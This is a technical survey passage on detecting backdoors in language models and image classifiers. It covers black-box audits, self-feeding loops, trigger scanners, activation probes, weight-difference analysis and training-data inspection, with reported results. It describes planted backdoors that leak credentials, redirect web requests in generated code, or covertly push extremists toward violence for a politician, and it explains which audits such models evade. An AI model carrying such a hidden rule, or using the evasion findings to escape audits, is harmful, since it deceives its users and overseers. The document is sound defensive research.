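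These results complicate the argument by Casper and colleagues that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. In principle, more information cannot hurt an auditor who makes the best possible use of it. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, state this as an inequality. Let D be the queries and answers the auditor has seen, V the model's explanation of its behaviour, and W the output of a white-box tool. The auditor has to predict the model's answer Y to a new input X. The best accuracy that any method of prediction could achieve is A₀ with D and V alone, and A₁ once W is added:

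$$A_0\le A_1\le A_0+\sqrt{\frac{I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}{2}}$$

A₁ cannot be lower than A₀, because the best auditor could always ignore W. The quantity I measures how much W adds to what the auditor already knows about Y. If W adds nothing, I is zero and the tool cannot help. A real investigator with a limited budget can still do worse with more tools, because deciding which results to ignore takes effort.

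Zhong and colleagues tested this with 720 small models that followed hidden decision rules, such as when to buy a car. An automated auditor saw ten of a model's inputs and answers, sometimes with one tool's output, and predicted further answers. When a model's explanation of its rule was accurate, asking for it worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When the explanation was missing or misleading, gradient-based tools improved the auditor's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while the logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. White-box access was therefore most useful when the model's explanation was unreliable, which a validator should expect with a deliberately concealed backdoor.

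The results may depend on how researchers make their test models. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained the same harmless habits into models by several methods and matched how strongly the models showed them. White-box tools still worked much better on some models than on others. They often did worse when researchers added the habit during a realistic post-training stage instead of in a separate round of training at the end, so results from the usual test models may be too optimistic.

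The error can also go the other way. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the original training for 80 of the *Pando* models had damaged their general abilities. When the models were retrained more gently, the logit lens improved most on those whose abilities had recovered most. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours also helps with behaviours that arise naturally.

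AuditBench is therefore weak evidence against giving validators access to weights. It tested five tools, all used by one small investigator, and did not test fine-tuning. Its best query methods also require more than an ordinary chat window, because the validator must control the markers and write part of the model's answer. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do this. With a hosted model, the validator should ask the developer for these functions even if the developer will not share the weights.

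### Feeding a model its own answers

Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, tested a method they called self-feeding, which needs fewer resources and no investigator. They sent a model an ordinary prompt, then sent its answer back as the next prompt, and repeated this for up to ten steps, each in a new conversation.

The method is related to having the model write the user's turn. When a model's answer is fed back to it as a user's message, the model may start writing the kind of messages that users sent in its training data. If many of those messages contained triggers, it may eventually write one, which activates the backdoor at the next step. In one chain that began with a question about Python, the model repeatedly generated questions about what help the user needed, then a request for database credentials, and one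 step later the payload.

Hasan and Hossain planted backdoors in six open-weight models with 3 to 15 billion weights. They tried 20 starting prompts on each backdoored model and on its clean original, and compared self-feeding with sending the same prompt ten times.

| Model | Prompts that exposed the backdoor, out of 20 | False alarms on the clean version, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 10 | 0 |
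| Mistral | 7 | 0 |
| Granite-4.0 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2 | 1 | 2 |
| Phi-4 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 | 0 | 0 |

Self-feeding flagged five of the six backdoored models. It raised 25 alarms, 23 of them on backdoored models, for a precision of 92.0%. Those 23 came from 120 attempts, a recall per prompt of 19.2%. Repeating the same prompt exposed a backdoor in only one of the 120 cases, and that prompt mentioned lost credentials, a topic close to the subject of many triggers.

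The result for Llama-3.2 is doubtful. The single detection on its backdoored version was in the surveillance category, as were both false alarms on its clean version, which had used related words in harmless text. Self-feeding flagged five of the six backdoored models and one of the six clean ones. If those rates held generally and one in 100 downloaded models had a backdoor, only about 5% of flagged models would be backdoored, but six clean models are too few for a reliable estimate.

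Stopping after four steps would have kept all five detections, removed both false alarms and used 60% fewer queries. But Hasan and Hossain identified that limit from the same results, so a validator would need to test it on new models before relying on it.

Hasan and Hossain also say that self-feeding could be much less effective at realistic rates of poisoning, which they have not tested. Triggered examples made up 80% of their fine-tuning data, a far larger share than Souly and colleagues needed for a working backdoor, so their models were unusually likely to write triggers when they imitated users. Their detector also looked for known malicious outputs, so a validator who did not know the payload would have to read the chains for anything strange.

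A recall of 19.2% per prompt sounds low, but a validator needs only one success. If every prompt had that chance on every model, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 would miss a given backdoor would be:

$$(1-0.192)^{20}\approx0.014$$

That is about 1.4%, yet self-feeding missed one of the six models. Bad luck could explain a single miss, since self-feeding would miss at least one of six models about 8% of the time. The uneven counts are stronger evidence against the assumption that every prompt has the same chance on every model. If that were true, counts as uneven as 10, 7, 4, 1, 1 and 0 would occur only about once in 10,000 experiments.

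The misses are not independent, because all 20 prompts are run on the same model, and anything about it that makes self-feeding work badly affects every prompt. If each prompt has a 5% chance of success, all 20 will miss about 36% of the time. If the chance is zero, more prompts will not help. Gemma-3's 20 misses are consistent with any chance per prompt from zero to about 14%, so they do not show whether more prompts would have helped. Hasan and Hossain did not try the original triggers on Gemma-3, which may never have learned the backdoor properly.

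## Searching for backdoors in a model's weights and activations

A validator with white-box access can look for a backdoor without guessing the right prompt, because the weights contain the planted rule even when the trigger is absent, and the activations change when it is present. The methods differ most in what else they require. Some need only the suspect model and a few ordinary inputs, while others also need a clean model for comparison or a collection of models already labelled as clean or backdoored.

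### Neural Cleanse and the smallest change that forces a class

Neural Cleanse (Bolun Wang and colleagues, 2019) detects backdoors in image classifiers by looking for a shortcut that a backdoor creates. An attacker usually has to alter much of a picture to make a clean model label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, but a patch the size of the trigger is enough in a backdoored model.

The validator takes some clean images x and chooses a class t. A mask m sets how strongly to overwrite each pixel, from 0 to 1, and a pattern Δ supplies the new pixels:

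$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. A search then looks for the mask and pattern that make this sum as small as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\ell(f(x'),t)\right]+\lambda\sum_i m_i$$

The loss ℓ falls as the model assigns more of the altered images to class t, and the sum over the mask penalises large changes. The validator repeats the search for every class and records the size L of each final mask.

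A class with an unusually small mask is suspicious. Neural Cleanse measures how unusual it is with the median absolute deviation, which one extreme value barely affects:

$$a_t=\frac{|L_t-M|}{1.4826\times\operatorname{median}_j|L_j-M|},\qquad M=\operatorname{median}_j L_j$$

The constant 1.4826 makes the unit comparable to a standard deviation when the mask sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its score is above 2.

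Suppose a model has seven classes, and the smallest masks that make it predict each one cover 50, 46, 54, 49, 58, 51 and 12 pixels. The median is 50, and the distances from it are 0, 4, 4, 1, 8, 1 and 38, with a median of 4. Neural Cleanse multiplies that 4 by a standard constant, 1.4826, to get a unit of about 5.9 pixels. The 12-pixel mask scores 38 ÷ 5.9, or about 6.4, so Neural Cleanse flags its class. That mask and its pattern also give the validator a rough copy of the trigger.

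In the original tests of Neural Cleanse, all six backdoored classifiers scored above 3 and their clean counterparts below 2. Most of those triggers were small patches, but many later attacks spread a faint change across the whole image, which no small mask can reproduce. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compares defences on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 means the defence changed nothing. On one standard set of small photographs, Neural Cleanse scored exactly 0.500 against five of seven later attacks, so it had probably found nothing to repair. It did better on three other datasets and averaged 0.773 over all 25 combinations of attack and dataset.

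### Why the method does not carry over to text

Neural Cleanse runs one search per class, but a text generator has no short list of classes. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token answers, so the validator would have to guess the payload before searching for the trigger.

The search also works less well on text than on images. Gradients indicate which slight changes to an image's pixels bring it closer to the chosen class, but a token can't be changed slightly, only replaced with another token. Some words also push a model towards an answer for ordinary reasons. A search for short triggers would report the word "dreadful", for example, because it can make a clean classifier call a film review negative.

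*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition to recover triggers from language models. In that competition, gradient-based searches achieved a recall of about 0.16, roughly the same as sampling sentences at random.

### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers*, which describes a scanner that takes its candidate triggers from text the suspect model writes.

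Language models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples most strongly. According to Microsoft, prompting such a model with only the special markers that structure a chat can make it write out fragments of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects this text using many settings for how the model chooses the next token (510, according to Khilar) and picks out distinctive strings as candidate triggers.

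It then adds each candidate to ordinary prompts and measures two effects. One is on attention. The tokens of a real trigger attend mainly to one another, almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. The other is on entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

If eight tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits. If a trigger gives one token a probability of 99% and another the remaining 1%, the entropy drops to 0.08 bits. A payload that is always the same text lowers entropy in this way because each next token becomes almost certain. The scanner combines these measurements into a ranked list of candidates. It needs no further training, gradients or knowledge of the payload.

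A candidate doesn't have to match the trigger exactly. Microsoft found that partial or corrupted triggers often activated the backdoor, and that in some models a single token of the trigger was enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful answers in tests, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

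Souly and colleagues' fine-tuned models, by contrast, mostly ignored phrases similar to the trigger. The training data may explain the difference, because examples that pair similar phrases with normal answers can teach a model a narrower trigger. A validator therefore can't count on a partial trigger to activate a backdoor.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner, tested on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed payload (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. In six other models, the payload was insecure code, which can take many forms, and the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of 13 about 5% of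 the time.

The scanner needs the model's files, so an outside validator cannot use it on a hosted model. Microsoft warns that it may miss triggers planted as fingerprints, which let owners recognise copies of their models. The scanner also relies on the model leaking poisoned examples it has memorised, and someone who plants a backdoor by editing neurons, as Zeng and colleagues did, uses no such examples.

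*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tested this dependence in September on a broader kind of backdoor, triggered by any message expressing obsessive love of Harry Potter, however the user worded it. The model, which had 7 billion weights, wrote 512 short texts freely, and only one was related to the backdoor. About 10% of the fine-tuning examples had contained the trigger or something close to it, so about 50 texts would have been related if the model had reproduced its training prompts in proportion.

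This test covered only the scanner's premise, since the researchers used one sampling setting and none of the scoring steps. Still, the result suggests the scanner would have difficulty detecting triggers defined by meaning. Even if a model did leak examples with such triggers, they might not share a string for the scanner to pick out.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Some detectors check one input at a time instead of the whole model. They can't work out an unknown trigger themselves, but they can flag it when an attacker uses it after the model is released.

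A linear probe is one of the cheapest. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described theirs in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). They recorded a model's activations on pairs of contrasting texts, such as "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether it was doing something dangerous. If the average activations are μ₊ for one side and μ₋ for the other, a new input x with activations h(x) gets the score

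$$s(x)=(\mu_+-\mu_-)\cdot h(x)$$

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the probe separated triggered inputs from normal ones with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered input would score higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. Generic pairs that contained no information about the trigger also worked.

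Researchers had built those models for the purpose, with openly hostile or harmful payloads. A direction based on danger might miss a backdoor that slightly favours one company's products, because the model's activations may not represent this as dangerous.

Keenan and colleagues use attribution instead of activations. They ask whether a small set of trusted inputs can account for the model's answer to a new input, because an outside validator rarely has the training examples.

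They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record the loss on each input every time. If a model recognises two aeroplanes by their wings, a change that disturbs its handling of wings will affect both pictures. If it labels a third picture "aeroplane" because of a trigger, the loss on that picture will tend to rise and fall independently of the others. The basic score is the average correlation between the new input x and the n trusted inputs z:

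$$A(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{corr}_w\left[\ell(z_i;w),\,\ell(x,\hat y;w)\right]$$

Here w stands for the altered weights and ŷ is the model's original answer to x, so the user does not need to know the correct answer. A low score indicates an anomaly.

On image classifiers, the best version that checked inputs one at a time averaged 0.93 on the defence scale, against 0.83 for the best earlier method. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the alarm threshold that gave the highest score, which a user without labelled attacks could not do. The method also weakened when poisoned examples were rare, averaging 0.63 when they made up 0.1% of the training data.

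Attribution had an AUROC of 0.98 to 1.00 on language models with 2 and 8 billion weights. The hardest trigger was a fact about the user's occupation that the model had to infer from a short biography. Attribution scored 0.98 on that trigger, while the best of four activation-based detectors scored 0.76.

Attribution is much slower than a probe because it requires repeated runs and gradient calculations. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast monitor first and using attribution only on the inputs it flags. The user also has to set a threshold. One that flags 5% of the trusted inputs would probably interrupt about one ordinary request in 20.

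### Matching a clean model's activations to the suspect's

Many models under suspicion are fine-tuned versions of a public model. Comparing the two helps a validator concentrate on what fine-tuning changed. A backdoor that was already in the public model would not show up as a difference, so that model has to be clean.

Haselhorst and colleagues take a clean model and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary user prompts. A rare trigger is very unlikely to appear in those prompts, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden rule. They then give both models new prompts and add up the differences in the direction of their activations over all layers l:

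$$D(x)=\sum_l\left[1-\cos\left(h_l^{\text{copy}}(x),\,h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right)\right]$$

The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts. A language model that had not been told about any backdoor wrote them to cover ordinary requests, but the researchers also specified a few groups that were close to the triggers.

For the Harry Potter backdoor, ordinary prompts about the books scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts expressing obsession with other fictional series scored 2.7 above. Neither kind of prompt meets the backdoor's condition, but together they suggest what it is. The score of 6.1 is hard to explain by chance. The score of 2.7 is weaker evidence, because one or two of 518 groups would exceed it by chance if the scores followed a normal distribution.

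The method separated real triggers from ordinary prompts in all eight backdoored models. It also detected a model that deliberately failed multiple-choice questions. On Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which had no planted backdoor, politically sensitive Chinese topics ranked first of the 518 groups. Those topics did not stand out in a similar comparison using Meta's Llama 2. On an older DeepSeek model, the signal was much weaker, and no relevant group reached the top ten. Like CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1, this comparison can't establish whether anyone intended the difference.

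A trigger that is an arbitrary string has no related topics, so a validator can't find it using ordinary prompts. In two models with such triggers, the highest-scoring groups were requests for help with crimes. This showed that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but it didn't reveal the string that switched the refusals off.

The choice of reference model also matters. On a ranking scale where 1 is perfect and random order scores about 0.28, the method scored about 0.75 on two backdoors with a closely related reference model and 0.39 to 0.48 with one from another company. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion weights. The method only ranks groups, and even a clean model has a highest-scoring group, so a person has to investigate what the top groups mean.

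The ranking could help with Microsoft's approach. When Haselhorst and colleagues scored the 512 free texts, the one about Harry Potter came second, behind a meaningless number. A validator could generate many more texts from a suspect model and read only the highest-scoring ones.

### Reading a trigger from changes in the weights

Khilar's method never runs the suspect. It subtracts a clean model's weights from the suspect's and asks which token the difference affects most. For a weight matrix M, let ΔW be the difference and x(k) the activations that represent token k when it reaches that part of the network. Khilar measures x(k) on the trusted base model. The raw score for a token is the average size of the change over the matrices examined at that point:

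$$\sigma(k)=\operatorname{mean}_M\left\lVert\Delta W_M\,x(k)\right\rVert$$

On its own, this score is nearly useless, because fine-tuning a given base model tends to affect the same tokens whatever the task. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore makes several clean fine-tunes and calculates the mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) of each token's score when comparing them with one another:

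$$z(k)=\frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

The method scores each token by its highest z across several early layers, then reports the highest-scoring token with at least three letters. In one model the trigger was a two-word phrase, and the method picked out the phrase's second word from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

The top result was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models. Eight were versions of SmolLM2 with 360 million weights, and six were versions of GPT-2-medium, which is about the same size. The 14 models contained only six different trigger phrases, each trained two or three times from different random starts, so the evidence is narrower than the count suggests. The method needed the comparison with clean fine-tunes. In a smaller test, it found all three triggers with that comparison and none with the raw score alone.

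Every backdoor made the model agree with a user's wrong answer about a capital city. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples, far more than an attacker on the open web could expect. Khilar tested no model with more than half a billion weights. The method would also miss a trigger made only of digits or very short words.

The same statistic can flag a model as backdoored, but an unfamiliar training recipe can cause it to raise false alarms. It initially flagged two of six clean models, but it flagged none after Khilar rescaled the weight changes to a typical size.

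A validator also can't learn how to repair the model from a successful search alone. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the attack success rate was still 97%. The rule apparently also depends on weights other than those that reveal the trigger.

### Asking a language model to review the changes

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) looks for the payload instead of the trigger. In the paper's scenario, a company receives an update to a small coding model with a written description of the intended changes. The main backdoor's trigger makes the model write code that sends web requests to a different address.

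A script compares the weights before and after the update and produces a one-page list of the tokens that the changes affect most. On a typical page from a backdoored model, one row shows that the update favours a different ending when the model is about to write the usual ending of a web address. GPT-6 Astra reads the page, the description and six example tasks, then decides whether the update does anything relevant to security that the description does not cover.

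| Update under review | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Main backdoor | 40 of 47 |
| Same backdoor with a new destination | 14 of 16 |
| Same backdoor with a look-alike address | 11 of 16 |
| Backdoor that adds an extra web request | 6 of 15 |
| Backdoor that changes one character of an address | 0 of 12 |
| Harmful changes that another language model proposed | 2 of 16 |
| Clean update | 7 of 320 |

Astra described the change correctly in all 40 successes with the main backdoor. When Bulut removed the rows that showed the change, Astra flagged none of the 47 updates. When the description permitted the new address, Astra flagged only one. Its judgement therefore depended on the evidence and on what the company had requested. Bulut had designed the page with the main backdoor in mind, so the lower rows of the table show how much the page's design matters.

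The language model added less than the headline result suggests. A short script that looked for new words in web addresses also found 40 of the 47 backdoors, though it flagged 26 clean updates, compared with the language model's seven. The main experiment used a model with only 270 million weights. In a small follow-up using a model with 1 billion weights, all nine backdoored updates were flagged and none of the 27 clean ones were.

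LoRA adapters are small sets of extra weights that people often share instead of a whole fine-tuned model. Using the page, Astra flagged none of 48 backdoored adapters. One of the page's two tables was empty for these adapters because they did not alter the part of the network that the table describes.

Running the model worked better. Bulut gave the models from before and after the update six ordinary tasks without the trigger, along with the correct answers, and listed the words that the update made more likely. With this list, Astra flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored updates, 41 of the 48 adapters, and only one of 160 clean updates. The backdoor had slightly raised the probability of its payload even in ordinary answers, although the models almost never wrote it there.

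A validator can make this comparison without the weights if the developer's interface reports, for both versions, the probability of each possible next token in a supplied text. The comparison takes only 12 runs, but it might not work on a backdoor that affects tasks unlike the examples.

Larger models have also given mixed results. Bulut reports that in Zeng and colleagues' study of models with edited neurons, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 could examine each model's weights and run it. Astra flagged 73% of 114 altered copies and one of 103 unedited public models, while Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56% of the altered copies and two of the unedited models. But Astra gave no verdict on the other 102 unedited models, so it never cleared a model.

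### Learning from labelled examples

A validator with many models already known to be backdoored or clean can train a classifier to tell the two apart. TrojAI, a programme of the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, gave research teams labelled collections of such models and tested their detectors on other models. Some rounds included clean models trained on data containing harmless decoy triggers, to catch detectors that reacted to any unusual pattern.

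One approach was to subtract the weights of a reference model and train a simple linear classifier on the difference. Bulut describes it as working well across several benchmarks, but the programme's final report (2026) concluded that weight analysis works best on smaller models with reference sets available. Performance "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures", as quoted by Khilar.

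Classifiers for LoRA adapters show the same pattern. Khilar cites detectors that separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly, one of which was calibrated on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. In another study, AUROC fell from 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on one with 7 billion. A threshold chosen for one model also did not work on others.

The labelled models must resemble the model being tested. If all the backdoored examples come from one training recipe, the classifier may learn to recognise the recipe instead of the backdoor. Few validators could afford to make hundreds of examples of a very large model. Kabra and colleagues trained a language model to read the weights of their tiny networks, which take little compute to produce. Bulut reports that even on these networks, the language model wrongly flagged 20% of clean ones when it detected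 94% of backdoored ones.

Labelled inputs can help once someone has found a trigger. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers planted harmless triggers that switch the output to French or German. They used sparse autoencoders to see which features in the activations responded to the triggers.

Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but a feature that detected a trigger did not always control the behaviour. In one layer of the model with 8 billion weights, the best French and German features detected triggers equally well. Artificially activating features made the model continue up to 95% of ordinary English prompts in French, but at most 7% in German. A validator who wants to remove a backdoor therefore has to test what each feature does. Training the autoencoders for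 a model with 24 billion weights did not reliably converge.

Working backwards from a known payload to an unknown trigger is harder. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this for triggers defined by meaning, such as the current year. They recovered the triggers of simple test backdoors, but their methods failed in more realistic settings.

### How the methods compare

An attacker who knows how a detector works can sometimes train a backdoor to evade it without weakening the backdoor. The results below come mostly from backdoors that were not designed to evade detection. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

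| Method | What it needs | Backdoors tested | Results | Known failures and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Weights and clean inputs | Mostly small patches in image classifiers | Flagged all 6 backdoored models in the original tests | Many triggers spread over a whole image; text generators |
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | Triggers in language models with up to 14 billion weights | Found 36 of 41; flagged 0 of 13 clean models | Varied payloads are harder; relies on memorised examples |
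| Linear probes | Activations and generic pairs of texts | Sleeper-agent models | AUROC above 0.99 | Cannot find an unknown trigger |
| Attribution to trusted inputs | Weights and trusted inputs | Image triggers; phrases and context in language models | 0.93 on the defence scale for images; AUROC of 0.98 to 1.00 for text | Cannot find an unknown trigger; slow; weak on images at 0.1% poisoning |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Weights and a clean, preferably related model | Topics, situations and fixed strings | Real triggers stood out in all 8 backdoored models | Cannot recover arbitrary strings; needs a person to interpret the ranking |
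| Khilar's weight comparison | Suspect and base weights, plus several clean fine-tunes | Six phrases in two small language models | Found part of the trigger in 14 of 14 models | Misses digits and very short words; untested above half a billion weights |
| Bulut's one-page review | Suspect and base weights, clean fine-tunes and example tasks | Changes to web requests in generated code | Flagged 40 of 47 with the main backdoor and 7 of 320 clean updates | Found 0 of 48 adapters and 0 of 12 one-character changes |
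| Classifiers trained on labelled models | Often hundreds of similar models | TrojAI collections; LoRA adapters | AUROC up to 1.00 on adapters for small models | Fell to 0.65 at 7 billion weights; thresholds did not transfer |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Activations and a known trigger | Language switching in models with 1 and 8 billion weights | Near-perfect recognition of the trigger | Features that recognise a trigger may not control the behaviour |

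## Inspecting training data and arranging access to it

A validator who queries a model or examines its weights has to infer a planted rule from its effects. Poisoned training examples may show the rule in plain text, including what triggers it and what the model then does. Reading the data may therefore reveal faults that a validator would have no reason to suspect from the model's answers.

### The same models audited through queries and data

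In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, published in May 2026, Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger tried both approaches. They fine-tuned open-weight Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to be secretly loyal to a particular politician. The models encouraged users with extreme views to act on them, even violently, when doing so would help the politician. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. The loyalty stayed narrow because the 60,237 training conversations included many in which the model refused, either because the user wasn't extreme or because the user supported someone else.

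Each model showed the loyalty in about 70% of 200 new conversations that met the condition. When the user supported a different politician, each model showed it in at most one conversation in 100.

The researchers then audited the models with five scripted techniques: direct questions, two kinds of prefilling, raw text completion, and having the model write the user's turns. They ran ten prompts per technique, three times each on every model. They repeated the audit at five levels of auditor knowledge.

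| Level | What the auditor knew | Successful attempts, all techniques and models | Best result for one technique on one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 450 | 0 of 30 |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0 of 450 | 0 of 30 |
| 3 | What activates this loyalty | 0 of 450 | 0 of 30 |
| 4 | Whom the model favours, but not what activates the loyalty | 21 of 450 (5%) | 5 of 30 (17%) |
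| 5 | Both | 52 of 450 (12%) | 10 of 30 (33%) |

The zeros are partly due to strict scoring, which counted an admission only if the model named the right politician, condition and behaviour. But an automated auditor that held whole conversations with the models did no better at the first three levels. At level 5, it drew out the loyalty in 40 to 50% of its conversations. However, the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations before any loyalty training, so a validator who tested only the suspect model could have wrongly concluded that a clean model had been trained to be loyal.

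Lamerton and Roger suggest testing many combinations of politician and condition and comparing the results. With 200 politicians, 50 conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, this would take 200,000 conversations. A validator with access to the training data could learn both the politician and the condition from a single poisoned example.

To test whether inspecting the training data would reveal the loyalty, the researchers trained three more models with 7 billion weights, diluting the poisoned conversations with increasing amounts of ordinary chat. These models still showed the loyalty in 56 to 65% of matching conversations. At level 4, no scripted technique exposed it in more than one of 30 attempts. The researchers then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a random sample of 100 conversations from each mixture and asked it to rate how concerning each conversation was as training data, from 1 to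 5. The prompt did not mention politics or loyalty.

| Poisoned share of the data | Poisoned conversations expected in the sample | Conversations rated 5 | Poisoned conversations among those rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 6 | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 3 | 1 (33%) |

The last column gives the monitor's precision. Lamerton and Roger do not report how many poisoned conversations it missed. If the samples contained the expected numbers of poisoned and clean conversations, the monitor gave the top rating to about 40% of the poisoned ones and 2% of the clean ones. At those rates, a dataset with one poisoned conversation in 1,000, roughly the share in Hu and colleagues' experiments, would produce about 50 false alarms for every poisoned conversation correctly flagged. The researchers argue that a single flagged example is enough to start an investigation,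 which works if the monitor flags three conversations but not if it flags thousands.

The poisoned conversations were also easy to recognise because they encouraged political extremism. If an attacker wanted a model to favour one company's products slightly, no single conversation would look alarming.

A backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase worked every time after fewer than 900 training examples, while the loyalty needed the full file of about 60,000. This comparison is more encouraging for data inspection, because a complicated hidden behaviour may require more poisoned data, giving inspectors more chances to find some.

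### How many documents to read

If a share p of the documents is poisoned, the number a validator must draw at random for a 95% chance of getting at least one is:

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

If one in 1,000 documents is poisoned, a validator would need to draw about 3,000 at random to be likely to include a poisoned one. If one in 200,000 is poisoned, the validator would need about 600,000. Souly and colleagues' largest model trained on 260 billion tokens with 250 poisoned documents. If its ordinary documents averaged 1,000 tokens, about one in a million was poisoned, and the validator would need to draw about 3 million.

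A monitor may sample a poisoned document without recognising it. A monitor that recognises 40% of them would have to read 1.5 million documents instead of 600,000. With a 2% false positive rate, it would also flag about 30,000 clean documents. People may do worse than language models. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which people recognised only 4.45% of the poisoned code examples.

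Sampling each source separately makes poisoned examples much easier to find. If an attacker put 250 poisoned examples into a post-training dataset of 10,000, a validator who sampled that dataset alone would probably find one within about 120 draws. The same examples would be nearly impossible to find in a random sample of all the data. Small datasets from a single contributor are therefore the best place to start.

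### Spectral signatures and activation clustering

A validator can look for training examples that a trained model processes unusually, rather than reading through the data. A backdoored classifier gives a stop sign with a trigger the same label as a real speed-limit sign, but it bases the first label on the trigger and the second on the sign itself. This difference may be visible in its activations.

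Spectral signatures, a method that Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, introduced for image classifiers, begins by training a network on the suspect data. For every training image x with a given label, the validator records the activations R(x) in one of the later layers and subtracts their average R̄. Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, then finds the direction v along which these centred activations vary most. Each image gets the score

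$$\tau_i=\left(\left(R(x_i)-\bar R\right)\cdot v\right)^2$$

Suppose 95 clean images lie near 0 along v and five poisoned ones lie near 10. The average is 0.5, so the clean images score about 0.25 and the poisoned ones about 90. The validator removes the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times the maximum number that could be poisoned, and trains a new network on the rest.

Tran and colleagues tested this on a collection of small photographs with 5,000 images per label. In some cases, adding 250 poisoned images made a network misclassify more than 90% of triggered test images. After they removed suspect images and retrained the network, that rate was within 1% of a clean network's. The same calculation did not work on raw pixels.

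They also proved a condition under which the method reliably separates the two groups. If the groups' average activations are μ_D and μ_W, neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, and a share ε of the images is poisoned, it is enough that

$$\lVert\mu_D-\mu_W\rVert^2\ge\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

The formula requires the averages to be about 11σ apart when 5% of examples are poisoned, and about 77σ apart when 0.1% are. The method can succeed with smaller gaps, but the formula indicates why rare poison is harder to find.

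Le and colleagues found that the usual settings were not the best in two-thirds of the attacks they tried on models that process code. In one case with 5% poisoned data, the trigger worked every time with the usual settings but only 4.29% of the time with better ones. No single choice of settings was best in every case. The original method also needs an upper limit on the share of poisoned data, which a defender rarely knows. The share of poisoned examples removed poorly predicted whether the retrained model was safe, perhaps because the few that remained were sometimes enough to implant the backdoor.

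*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that also starts from a network trained on the suspect data. The validator takes the activations of the last hidden layer for all examples with one label, compresses them to fewer dimensions and splits them into two clusters, using the standard k-means algorithm to put each example in the cluster with the nearer centre. In the paper's tests, the method separated more than 99% of the poisoned examples from the clean ones.

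The algorithm always produces two clusters, even from clean data, so the validator has to judge whether the split is a sign of poisoning. Clean data tended to split into clusters of similar size, while poisoned examples formed a smaller cluster. The validator can also check the silhouette score, which measures how much closer examples are to their own cluster than to the other. Chen and colleagues suggest treating a score above about 0.10 to 0.15 as suspicious. A slower test is to retrain the network without one cluster and see how it labels the removed examples. If they were labeled as speed-limit signs in the training data but the new network calls them stop signs, they were probably poisoned. People can also look at the average image of each cluster, which in one test showed stop signs with a sticker.

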